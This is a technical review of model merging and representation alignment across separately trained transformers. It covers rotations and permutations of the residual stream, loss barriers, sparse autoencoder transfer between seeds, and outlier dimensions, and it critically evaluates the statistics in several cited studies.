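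Suppose A's vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and B's are $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(-0.8,0.6)$. The Procrustes rotation matches them exactly. The best permutation leaves a total squared distance of 1.6, and the best signed permutation leaves 0.8.

Hidden neurons need a permutation instead. Give each pair of neurons, $i$ in A and $j$ in B, a score for how well their incoming and outgoing weights agree once B's stream has the right rotation:

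$$C_{ij}=w^A_{\text{in},i}\cdot Rw^B_{\text{in},j}+w^A_{\text{out},i}\cdot Rw^B_{\text{out},j}.$$

The task is to pair every neuron in A with a different neuron in B so that the total score is as high as possible. This is the assignment problem, and taking the best pair first can go wrong. With the scores

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}9&8\\8&1\end{pmatrix},$$

the best single pair scores 9 but forces a second pair that scores 1, while the other pairing totals 16. The Hungarian algorithm finds the optimum in a time that grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so nobody has to try all $512!$ orders.

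Pairing heads is the same problem on a smaller scale. The quantity to minimize, summed over pairs, is the squared difference between the two heads' products $W_Q^\top W_K$ plus that between their products $W_OW_V$, again after rotating B's stream. These products don't depend on the maps inside the heads, so one can pair the heads first and find those maps afterward.

Comparing neurons requires the rotation, and fitting the rotation requires knowing which neurons belong together, so Theus and colleagues alternate between the steps. In their vision transformers, the barrier stopped falling after about five rounds. The joint problem is NP-hard, so this method isn't guaranteed to find the best combination.

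Unlike the methods above, *Functional Equivalence in Attention* also fits separate maps inside the heads. For models without rotary encoding, it first finds the best rotation for each pair of heads, then improves it by gradient descent over all invertible matrices.

The effect was large in six-layer models whose two copies differed only in the first attention layer. Pairing the heads without rotating inside them left 41 to 96 percent of the original barrier. Adding those rotations reduced this to 10 to 16 percent, and the full method reduced it to 7 to 12 percent. Because the other layers were frozen and identical, both copies used the same coordinates for the residual stream. The experiment therefore shows that aligning heads helps, but it doesn't test alignment of the stream.

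Fitting the weights doesn't account for how well the averaged network performs, so Theus and colleagues add a refinement step called learned matching. At each step they draw a mixing weight $\lambda$ between 0.4 and 0.6, use it to average A with the transformed B, and compute the averaged network's loss on a batch of training data. They use the gradient of this loss to update only the transformation. After each update they replace the stream matrix with the nearest rotation and the other matrices with the nearest permutations. Rounding to a permutation has no useful gradient, so they compute the gradient as if the rounding had not happened, a trick called the straight-through estimator.

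### BERT and the failure of stream permutations

In *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, Verma and Elbayad (2024) made an early attempt to align transformers using only permutations. They ran five MultiBERTs, which are versions of BERT-base with different starting weights and data order, on 100,000 sentences from books. They then correlated each coordinate of one model with each coordinate of another and solved the assignment problem to find the permutation with the highest total correlation.

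Aligning the heads and hidden neurons helped. With the hidden neurons aligned, plain averaging of the attention weights gave a barrier of 4.31, and aligning the heads as well reduced it to 3.71. A permutation that mixed coordinates from different heads reduced it only to 3.97.

Permuting the residual stream, however, raised the barrier. When Verma and Elbayad aligned only the weights connected to the stream, the barrier was 4.95 with the coordinates left in their original order. It was 7.58, 7.41 and 7.34 with permutations computed from the embeddings, the last layer and all layers, respectively.

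Their explanation is that the skip connections force all layers to share one permutation, which leaves little freedom to find a good one. This is true, and it could explain why no permutation helps much, but it doesn't explain why the fitted ones did harm. The original order is itself a shared permutation, so the best one can't be worse than 4.95. The harm means that high correlation between activations was a poor guide to which weights can be averaged. Allowing a separate permutation at each point in the network, which no longer preserves the function, didn't help either and gave 9.38.

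BERT is also a special case, because the only exact symmetries of its post-norm stream are permutations, apart from a flip of all signs at once. Verma and Elbayad therefore searched nearly the whole set. Two BERTs could still represent similar features in directions that differ by a rotation, and no exact symmetry would then align them. The experiment can't show whether a rotation would succeed where permutations fail, since BERT doesn't allow one.

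I would not read much into the exact order of these numbers, either. A barrier of almost 5 nats means the averaged model has lost most of its ability to predict words, so we are comparing badly damaged networks. In BERTs fine-tuned for classification, where most barriers were much lower, permuting the stream helped slightly.

### Rotating the stream of pre-norm models

Theus and colleagues applied the full procedure to models whose streams can be rotated. They trained vision transformers from four seeds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They also trained two small GPT-2 models, each with 6 layers and 512 stream coordinates, on a collection of books. The table gives the barriers on test data. In it, "Activations" means the correlation method of Verma and Elbayad.

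| Alignment | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activations, permutations only | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Fit to the weights, stream rotated | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Refined on the loss, stream permuted | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Refined on the loss, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The methods in the last two rows differ only in how they align the residual stream. A learned permutation leaves a clear barrier in all three cases, while a learned rotation removes it for the image models and reduces it by about three quarters for GPT-2.

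The refinement hardly changed the permutations of heads and hidden neurons obtained by fitting to the weights. Nearly all the improvement came from adjusting the residual stream's rotation. Theus and colleagues call this adjustment minor because most of its angles were below 45 degrees, but a 45-degree turn is still large, since it moves a vector's tip by 77 percent of the vector's length.

Li and Shen extended the method to public models with up to 7 billion parameters. They keep the discrete permutations fixed after the fit to the weights, add invertible maps inside the heads, and learn transformations of both networks instead of one. For each size of Pythia, they aligned a model trained on a large text collection with one trained on a deduplicated version of it. These are the barriers on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles:

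| Alignment | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| Fit to the weights | 6.04 | 5.65 | 4.75 |
| Learned, method of Theus and colleagues | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Learned, one network transformed | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Learned, both networks transformed | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Transforming both networks adds no freedom over transforming one. If A's stream is rotated by $R_A$ and B's by $R_B$, every mixture computes the same function as a mixture of the original A with B rotated by $R_A^{-1}R_B$. Li and Shen prove this for all their transformations. The drop from 0.27 to 0.18 therefore comes from an easier search through the same possibilities. A high barrier may likewise only mean that the search failed, and permutations are harder to search by gradient descent than rotations. This could explain part of the gap between 0.45 and 0.00 on CIFAR-10.

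Pythia-6.9B reached a barrier of 0.18, but the barrier for OLMo-7B, a model of about the same size, only fell from 8.10 to 1.53. At the midpoint, OLMo's perplexity was 51.8, compared with 10.8 and 11.6 for the two original models. Li and Shen suggest that the gap between Pythia and OLMo comes from differences in training data, initialization and optimization. They also used a lower learning rate for OLMo's alignment, so a longer search might have lowered the barrier further.

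The results in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* were also mixed. When the whole model was retrained, barriers vanished only on small datasets and remained on ImageNet, WikiText and two other large text collections. But the paper's method aligns heads and hidden neurons without rotating the residual stream, which may be why the barriers remained. According to the paper, no known test can show that an alignment is the best possible, so it is hard to prove that two networks cannot be connected.

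### The right symmetry, or just more freedom?

These numbers are not enough to establish that separately trained streams have no coordinates in common. If each coordinate in one network had a counterpart in the other, a permutation should have been enough to align them. But every permutation is also a rotation, so the best rotation always does at least as well as the best permutation. Only the size of the rotation's advantage is evidence, and a rotation is far more flexible. Choosing one of the $256!$ permutations takes 1,684 bits, about as many as 53 ordinary 32-bit numbers. A rotation of 256 coordinates has 32,640 free parameters, and the refinement tunes them on the same loss that defines the barrier.

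Training may find a mixture that performs well even if the two streams do not correspond. This would not be overfitting in the usual sense, because the barrier is 0.00 on test images.

Even a permutation can give a low loss barrier without bringing the two networks' weights closer together. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, compared permutations fitted to the weights with permutations tuned on the loss. In VGG11, an image network without a residual stream, both reached low barriers, 0.04 and 0.06. The permutations fitted to the weights brought the networks 6.6 percent closer together and partly aligned the main singular vectors of their weight matrices. The tuned permutations did not bring the networks closer, and their alignment score was 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

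Research on model stitching, which feeds one network's activations through a trained map into the later layers of another, has run into the same difficulty. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) tried stitching within a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself. When they trained the maps on the task, this held for only 64 percent of layers in a ResNet and 24 percent in a small vision transformer. It held for every layer when they fitted the maps directly to the activations. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched clustered random noise into trained image classifiers.

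Li and Shen's results suggest that their aligning transformations adapted to WikiText. They trained the transformations on about 410 million tokens of it. The two original Pythia-160M models have perplexities of 71.3 and 64.7 on WikiText. After alignment, mixtures with 90 percent of one model and 10 percent of the other have much lower perplexities, 45.4 and 47.8. Without alignment, the same mixtures have perplexities of 141 and 155. The transformations can't improve the original models, but they can change the effect of mixing in a little of the other model. Averaging alone may help somewhat, as it does in ensembles, but a drop this large looks like adaptation to the text. The barrier is 0.18 nats when measured from the original models and 0.57 nats when measured from the two aligned mixtures.

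The benefit also carries over poorly to other tasks. On a set of science questions, Pythia-1B scored 83.9 percent, the aligned mixture 64.4 and the unaligned one 35.5. Li and Shen attribute this to the limited training of the transformations, which included no such tasks. Their ablations don't isolate the effect of rotating the stream, since none replaces the rotation with a permutation.

The evidence from the smaller models is better, because some of it involves no tuning on the loss. On CIFAR-10, the rotation fitted only to the weights left a barrier of 0.36, compared with 0.45 for the permutations tuned on the loss. The tuned permutations did better on CIFAR-100, and the two methods were level on GPT-2. When Theus and colleagues fitted both kinds of transformation to the weights alone, the barrier fell steadily over the rounds with rotations but barely changed with permutations.

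A Procrustes fit slightly aligns even unrelated weights. For two random Gaussian matrices with $d$ rows and many more columns, $n$, the cosine similarity after the best rotation is about $0.85\sqrt{d/n}$. The vision transformer's blocks read from and write to the residual stream through 12,288 vectors of 256 coordinates, so the similarity expected by chance is about 0.12. A fit this weak is unlikely to explain a drop in the barrier from 1.69 to 0.36.

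The starting point of the refinement also mattered. When it started from the alignment fitted to the weights, the barrier reached zero within one or two passes through the data. When it started from no alignment, part of the barrier remained after 15 passes, even though the refinement could adjust the same 32,640 parameters. Being able to adjust these parameters was therefore not enough in practice to remove the barrier, though a poor starting point makes any search harder.

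A rotation very probably captures something real in the small models that a permutation misses. The evidence is much weaker for Pythia, where fitting to the weights helped almost not at all and raised the barrier at two of the three sizes in the table. Nearly all the improvement for Pythia therefore depends on tuning.

Even if rotations do have a real advantage, the streams could still share some coordinates. A rotation can map a few axes of one network exactly onto axes of the other and mix the rest. Outlier dimensions could correspond in this way, and the barrier would not reveal it. The permutations in these tests also had no sign flips. Once the gains and the mean are folded in, flipping the sign of a single coordinate preserves the function, so the tests would have counted a coordinate as unmatched if its counterpart had the opposite sign.

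Theus and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of the fitted rotation are spread evenly around the unit circle, and took this as a sign that the rotation is largely arbitrary. But the eigenvalues of a large random permutation are also spread around the circle. The entries of the matrix would be more informative. Each row has one entry near $1$ or $-1$ if the coordinates correspond, while the entries are all around $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 0.06, in magnitude if they don't.

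One control for flexibility uses two networks whose correct alignment is known. Two runs start from the same checkpoint, late enough that they keep the same coordinates but early enough that averaging their weights still raises the loss. A random signed permutation then scrambles one of the networks, so the correct alignment is the inverse of that permutation. If a rotation tuned on the loss gives a much lower barrier than the correct alignment, the extra improvement comes from flexibility, and a similar gap between separately trained networks is weak evidence about their coordinates.

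Another control uses three separately trained networks, A, B and C. One aligns B and C to A, then measures the barrier between the aligned B and C, a pair that was never tuned directly. B and C should also match each other if the rotations reflect a real correspondence, but might not if each rotation only fits the loss surface around its own pair. Ito and colleagues ran this test on image networks with permutations, and the barrier between B and C was lower when the permutations were fitted to the weights than when they were tuned on the loss. Theus and colleagues leave aligning more than two transformers to future work.

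## Comparing residual streams across training runs

Aligning weights did not show whether a single stream coordinate in one training run has a counterpart in another. A more direct approach is to run the same text through both networks, record every coordinate, and look for pairs whose values rise and fall together. *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early study of separately trained networks, asked whether such one-to-one matching might fail only because one network's space is a rotated version of the other's. For the residual stream, part of the answer follows from the symmetries of training.

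### What training symmetry predicts

In a transformer without per-coordinate gains, rotation-symmetric starting weights and a rotation-equivariant optimizer make every rotated copy of the trained network equally likely. If two such networks, A and B, learn exactly the same features, which is the best case for matching, then B's stream vector is always $x_B=Rx_A$, where $R$ is a uniformly random rotation.

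If A's coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between coordinate $i$ of A and coordinate $j$ of B is the entry $R_{ji}$. With 512 coordinates, a typical entry has magnitude $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.044$, and the largest magnitude among the 512 entries for a given coordinate is about 0.14. Two networks with identical features would therefore have no coordinates that match better than chance.

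Real streams have much of their variance in a few directions, which raises the level of chance. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance along principal component $k$, two random directions have a typical correlation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}}.$$

When 20 components share the variance equally, this chance correlation is 0.22 whatever the width of the stream, and the best match among several hundred candidates is higher. A correlation of 0.3 may therefore be due to chance. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that, for hidden neurons at all but the narrowest widths, two untrained networks had a higher correlation after the best permutation than two trained ones. A sensible baseline is the same measurement after randomly rotating one network's activations.

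Adam breaks the argument because it is equivariant only under rotations that are signed permutations. Coordinate 17 in one run may therefore correspond to a single coordinate in the other, though that coordinate is no more likely to be 17 than 402. Even this correspondence is not guaranteed, because Adam could align different features with the axes in different runs, or align a few extreme directions with axes and leave everything else in arbitrary directions.

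Two networks may therefore have learned the same features even if a permutation match fails. The features may be rotated in one network relative to the other. The angle between two features may also differ, say 90 degrees in one network and 60 in the other. In that case no rotation would match them either, though a general linear map could.

### Do the coordinates match better than chance?

*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compares the "convergent basis hypothesis", that separately trained networks develop matching units, with the "arbitrary basis hypothesis", that they share only the geometry of their representations. Copies of the image network ResNet20 trained from different seeds matched significantly better in their original coordinates than after a rotation, and the match worsened gradually as the rotation grew. This is expected of a network that applies ReLU to its residual stream.

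de Varda and colleagues ran a similar test on the residual streams of 12 language models. They gave each model 627 sentences and averaged its stream vectors over each sentence, leaving out the first token and some final ones because their huge values inflated the results. For every coordinate of one model they picked the coordinate of another model with the highest absolute correlation, then measured the correlation of that pair on held-out sentences. Several coordinates could share a partner, so the match did not have to be a permutation.

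The average correlation between Pythia-160M and each of the other models was 0.27. Randomly rotating one model in the pair reduced it to 0.25. The drop was small but occurred in all 12 pairs. The pair with the highest correlation, 0.30, included a second Pythia-160M trained with a different seed, but its drop was about as large as the others. The best rotation the researchers could find gave a far better match than the models' own coordinates.

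A difference of 0.02 could arise if every coordinate matched slightly better than chance, or if about 3 percent of them matched perfectly and the rest not at all. Three perfectly matched outliers among 768 coordinates would add only 0.003, so a handful of outliers can't fully explain the difference.

The test could also give the unrotated network a higher score even if the other network's axes were arbitrary. A random rotation makes a network's coordinates more alike, since each becomes a mixture of all the original ones. Before the rotation, some coordinates may carry little except one dominant signal, and these would match well with any target that carries mostly the same signal, whichever axes the target uses. De Varda and colleagues rotate each network of a pair in turn, but not both at once, so they don't test whether the advantage persists against a rotated target. If it did, it could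 not come from matching axes.

The training history makes the result more believable, though it doesn't remove this problem. The researchers compared pairs of seeds at five Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. At the start of training, the advantage over a random rotation was 0.003, not clearly different from zero. By the end it was 0.014, and most of the increase came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 steps. They suggest, but did not test, that Adam may cause this advantage through the feed-forward output weights. Hidden neurons have a privileged basis and can recur across runs, so a stream coordinate that receives most of its input from a few of them may respond to the same things they do.

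They also compared the two networks' overall geometry by measuring how similar the distances between sentences were in each. Rotation doesn't change these distances. At 160 and 410 million parameters, this similarity rose throughout training, while the coordinate match peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, then fell and only partly recovered.

### A feature dictionary on the wrong network

The strongest claim for a random rotation comes from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a stream vector as a combination of a few learned features, chosen from many more features than the stream has coordinates. In the standard design, as described in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), an encoder computes how strongly each feature is present and a decoder adds up the features' directions:

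$$f=\sigma(W_ex+b_e),\qquad \hat x=\sum_i f_i\,d_i+b_d.$$

Training makes $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping most of the strengths $f_i$ at zero. The vectors $d_i$ then serve as a dictionary of features.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, applied such dictionaries to nine Pythia-70M models trained with different seeds. The stream has 512 coordinates and each dictionary has 4,096 features. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the average vector, and negative for anything worse. When a dictionary trained on seed 1 was used on the other seeds, its average explained variance ranged from $-2.11$ to 0.75 depending on the layer, and was always negative from the third layer's output onward. McCann then used the Procrustes method to fit one rotation to the activations for each pair of models at each layer. After the other seed's stream was rotated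 into seed 1's coordinates, the same dictionary's explained variance was between 0.85 and 0.99.

A small transformer trained to check nested brackets gave similar results, including when its copies shared no weights. McCann concludes that separately trained transformers compute the same function in coordinates that differ by "an essentially uniform random rotation".

The failure without a rotation is evidence that the streams use different coordinates, but a difference short of a random rotation can also cause it. McCann also compared two checkpoints of a single Pythia-70M run, at steps 3,000 and 143,000. A dictionary from the earlier checkpoint had an explained variance of $-0.86$ on the later one, although much of the basis had survived.

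The recovery after the rotation is weaker evidence of shared features than it appears. On the bracket model, McCann ran a dictionary on Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The dictionary explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 for rotated activations from another seed. A good reconstruction may therefore require little more than aligning the directions of high variance.

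A few tokens could also dominate the score. If the first token's vector is 50 times as long as the others, it accounts for about 91 percent of the total squared length in a 256-token sequence. De Varda and colleagues excluded such tokens for this reason, but McCann doesn't mention doing so.

Comparing individual features is more informative. McCann ran the same text through two Pythia models and compared how strongly each feature of seed 1's dictionary responded in each. A rotation raised the average correlation from between 0.01 and 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. With the rotation, between 15 and 51 percent of features had correlations above 0.5. The rotation recovers a good deal of shared structure, but in most layers the majority of features still respond quite differently in the two networks. These correlations seem too low to support McCann's description of the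 part that a rotation doesn't capture as small.

### Is the rotation really random?

McCann's case for uniform randomness rests mainly on two measurements of the fitted rotation $R$. One is its distance from the identity,

$$\lVert R-I\rVert=\sqrt{2d-2\operatorname{tr}R},$$

where the trace $\operatorname{tr}R$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. A uniformly random rotation has a trace close to zero, so for $d=512$ the distance should be 32.00. The average over all pairs and layers was 31.99. The other measurement compares the eigenvalues of $R$ with those of uniformly random rotations, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It found no difference.

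Neither measurement can distinguish a random rotation from a random permutation. A random permutation of 512 coordinates leaves one in place on average, so its distance from the identity is about 31.97. The eigenvalues can't separate the two either, for the same reason as with the rotations that Theus and colleagues fitted. Each cycle of length $m$ in a permutation contributes $m$ evenly spaced eigenvalues, and a random permutation of this size has about seven cycles. Its gap from a uniform distribution is therefore at most about $7/512=0.014$, and the test needs a gap of roughly 0.06 to reject uniformity. McCann's $R$ would have passed both tests even if every coordinate of one network had matched a coordinate of the other perfectly.

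The measurements show that coordinates do not keep the same index from one seed to another. For the two checkpoints of a single run, the distance from the identity was only 16.81, which means an average diagonal entry of 0.72, whereas between seeds the average is almost exactly zero.

McCann also tested whether $R$ was a permutation. The nearest permutation was at a distance of 29.6 from $R$, hardly closer than the identity. The distance would have been zero if $R$ were a permutation, so this excludes a general one-to-one match between coordinates. This agrees with the large gap that de Varda and colleagues found between the models' own coordinates and the best rotation.

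McCann attributes the difference between 29.6 and 32.0 to the search itself, since the best of many permutations will always fit a random matrix a little. The numbers don't quite bear this out. A permutation picks one entry from each row of $R$. In a uniformly random rotation of this size, the largest entry in a row averages 0.134, so even picking the largest entry in every row gives a distance of

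$$\sqrt{1024-2\cdot512\cdot0.134}=29.8.$$

A distance of 29.6 requires an average entry of 0.144. About six perfectly matched coordinates would make up the difference, but so would a search that could also flip signs, because the largest entries in absolute value average 0.143. The distance is therefore consistent with a few matched coordinates but doesn't prove there are any. Outlier dimensions are the obvious candidates, and printing the largest entries of $R$ would show whether they match.

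The fit can also make $R$ look more random than the true relation between the networks. The Procrustes fit depends on how the two streams vary together, so sampling noise largely determines how $R$ pairs directions with little variance. If 100 directions carry 99 percent of the variance, the explained variance could be close to 0.99 however $R$ maps the other 412, which account for 65 percent of its free parameters. The fit between checkpoints found a preserved basis, so the method doesn't only fit noise, but McCann doesn't report how stable $R$ is when fitted to a different batch of text.

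### A cosine that is too high

One of McCann's results conflicts with the rotation account. McCann also trained a separate dictionary on each seed and matched each feature in one dictionary to the most similar decoder direction in another. The cosine similarity of these matches averaged between 0.91 and 0.93 in the intermediate layers, with no rotation applied.

If the two streams differ by a random rotation, this is far too high. The best of $M$ random directions in $d$ dimensions has a cosine of roughly

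$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{d}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln4096}{512}}=0.18$$

with a given vector, and the exact value is slightly lower. McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated frame. But the decoder directions have to add up to the stream vector. If one network's stream is a rotated version of the other's, its decoder directions must be rotated too.

A possible explanation is that the dictionaries began from the same random numbers. If training moved many decoder directions only a little, those directions would still be similar across the dictionaries afterwards, whatever the two networks had learned. McCann doesn't say how the dictionaries were initialized. The explanation would be easy to check by training two dictionaries from different random numbers, or by comparing each with its own starting values.

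McCann uses the high cosines to argue that earlier studies relied on a misleading measure when they took similar values as evidence of shared features. If the cosines come from a shared starting point, they reflect only these dictionaries and are not evidence against those studies. The failed reconstructions and the fitted rotations would hold whatever the cause of the high cosines.

### Outlier dimensions as anchors

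If outlier dimensions corresponded between seeds, they could serve as anchors that determine part of the rotation without a fit. The simplest correspondence would be outliers that always occur at the same coordinates. The table shows where Kovaleva et al., Puccetti et al. and McClendon et al. found them. The entries for BERT are outliers in the normalization weights, and the others are the three largest coordinates on the token that attracts surplus attention.

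| Model | Training run | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | original | 308, 381 |
| BERT-base | another seed | 218, 674 |
| BERT-medium | published model | 400, 427 |
| BERT-medium | retrained by Kovaleva and colleagues | 417 |
| BERT-medium | start S, ordinary text | 281, 378 |
| BERT-medium | start S, fewer separator tokens | 378 |
| BERT-medium | start S, common words often replaced | 353, 362 |
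| 51-million-parameter model | first seed | 207, 308, 399 |
| 51-million-parameter model | second seed | 114, 263, 399 |
| Pythia-410M | original run | 130, 357, 966 |
| Pythia-410M | first rerun | 27, 110, 345 |
| Pythia-410M | second rerun | 216, 424, 584 |

Outlier positions almost never repeat across models trained from different starting weights. The one exception is coordinate 399, which is an outlier in the two smallest models of McClendon and colleagues. Two random sets of three coordinates out of 512 overlap about 1.8 percent of the time, so one repeat among several pairs is weak evidence of a pattern. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that two published versions of BERT-base, one from Google and one from Hugging Face, had outliers at different positions and with opposite signs.

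Two of the three BERT-medium models trained from the same starting weights (start S in the table) share an outlier at coordinate 378, which would happen by chance about 0.4 percent of the time. The third, trained on the text with fewer common words, had its outliers elsewhere. The starting weights thus seem to make certain coordinates more likely to become outliers, and the data help determine which ones do. A plausible reason is that a very common word such as "the" happens to start with an extreme value in one coordinate of its embedding, which training then amplifies.

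The Pythia seeds can't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the data order, because each new seed changed both. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine additional runs at each of five model sizes for *PolyPythias*. They shuffled the documents before cutting them into sequences, so the sequences themselves also differed between runs. A cleaner design would train with every combination of several starting weights and several data orders, then check which of the two the outliers follow.

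Some reports that outlier dimensions persist across seeds compare fine-tuning runs of a single pretrained model. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023), for example, found that a small set of outlier dimensions recurred in each model across tasks and fine-tuning seeds. BERT and DistilBERT also share their four most common outliers, as expected, since DistilBERT is a smaller model initialized from BERT's weights. Shared outlier positions are a sign that models descend from the same pretrained weights, and they don't help align networks trained from separate initializations.

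An anchor doesn't need to have the same coordinate number in both models if we can recognize the outlier by what it does. Results from Puccetti and colleagues are somewhat encouraging. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, a related model trained separately, each have two outliers with distinct profiles. Disabling coordinate 381 in BERT or 588 in RoBERTa does the most damage in the middle layers, while disabling 308 in BERT or 77 in RoBERTa does the most damage near the end. One could pair the outliers on this basis, but similar profiles across layers are only weak evidence that they have the same function.

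Massive activations look less promising. In the three Pythia-410M runs, the largest coordinates appear to serve a single function together. When McClendon and colleagues removed single large coordinates from an intermediate checkpoint, attention to the first token fell by only 0.004 to 0.015. Removing the top three together reduced it by 0.08, more than the separate effects combined. The number of such coordinates also varies from one to three between seeds. If three coordinates in one network serve the same function as one coordinate in another, no pairing of individual coordinates is correct, and only the combined direction could correspond.

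Even perfect anchors would determine little of the rotation between two runs. A rotation of 512 coordinates has 130,816 free parameters. Knowing three pairs of matching directions reduces this to 129,286, a drop of about 1 percent, and knowing one pair reduces it by only 0.4 percent. The rotation of the other 500 or so dimensions would still have to be fitted to ordinary activations.

No study has yet settled whether the outlier coordinates in separately trained copies of one model serve the same function. Entries near 1 or $-1$ in a fitted rotation would not be enough evidence. If each network has one very large coordinate on the first token, a Procrustes fit will pair the two because of their size, even if their functions differ. A better test would disable the candidate outlier in each network and compare how the next-token predictions change, with other pairs of large coordinates as controls.
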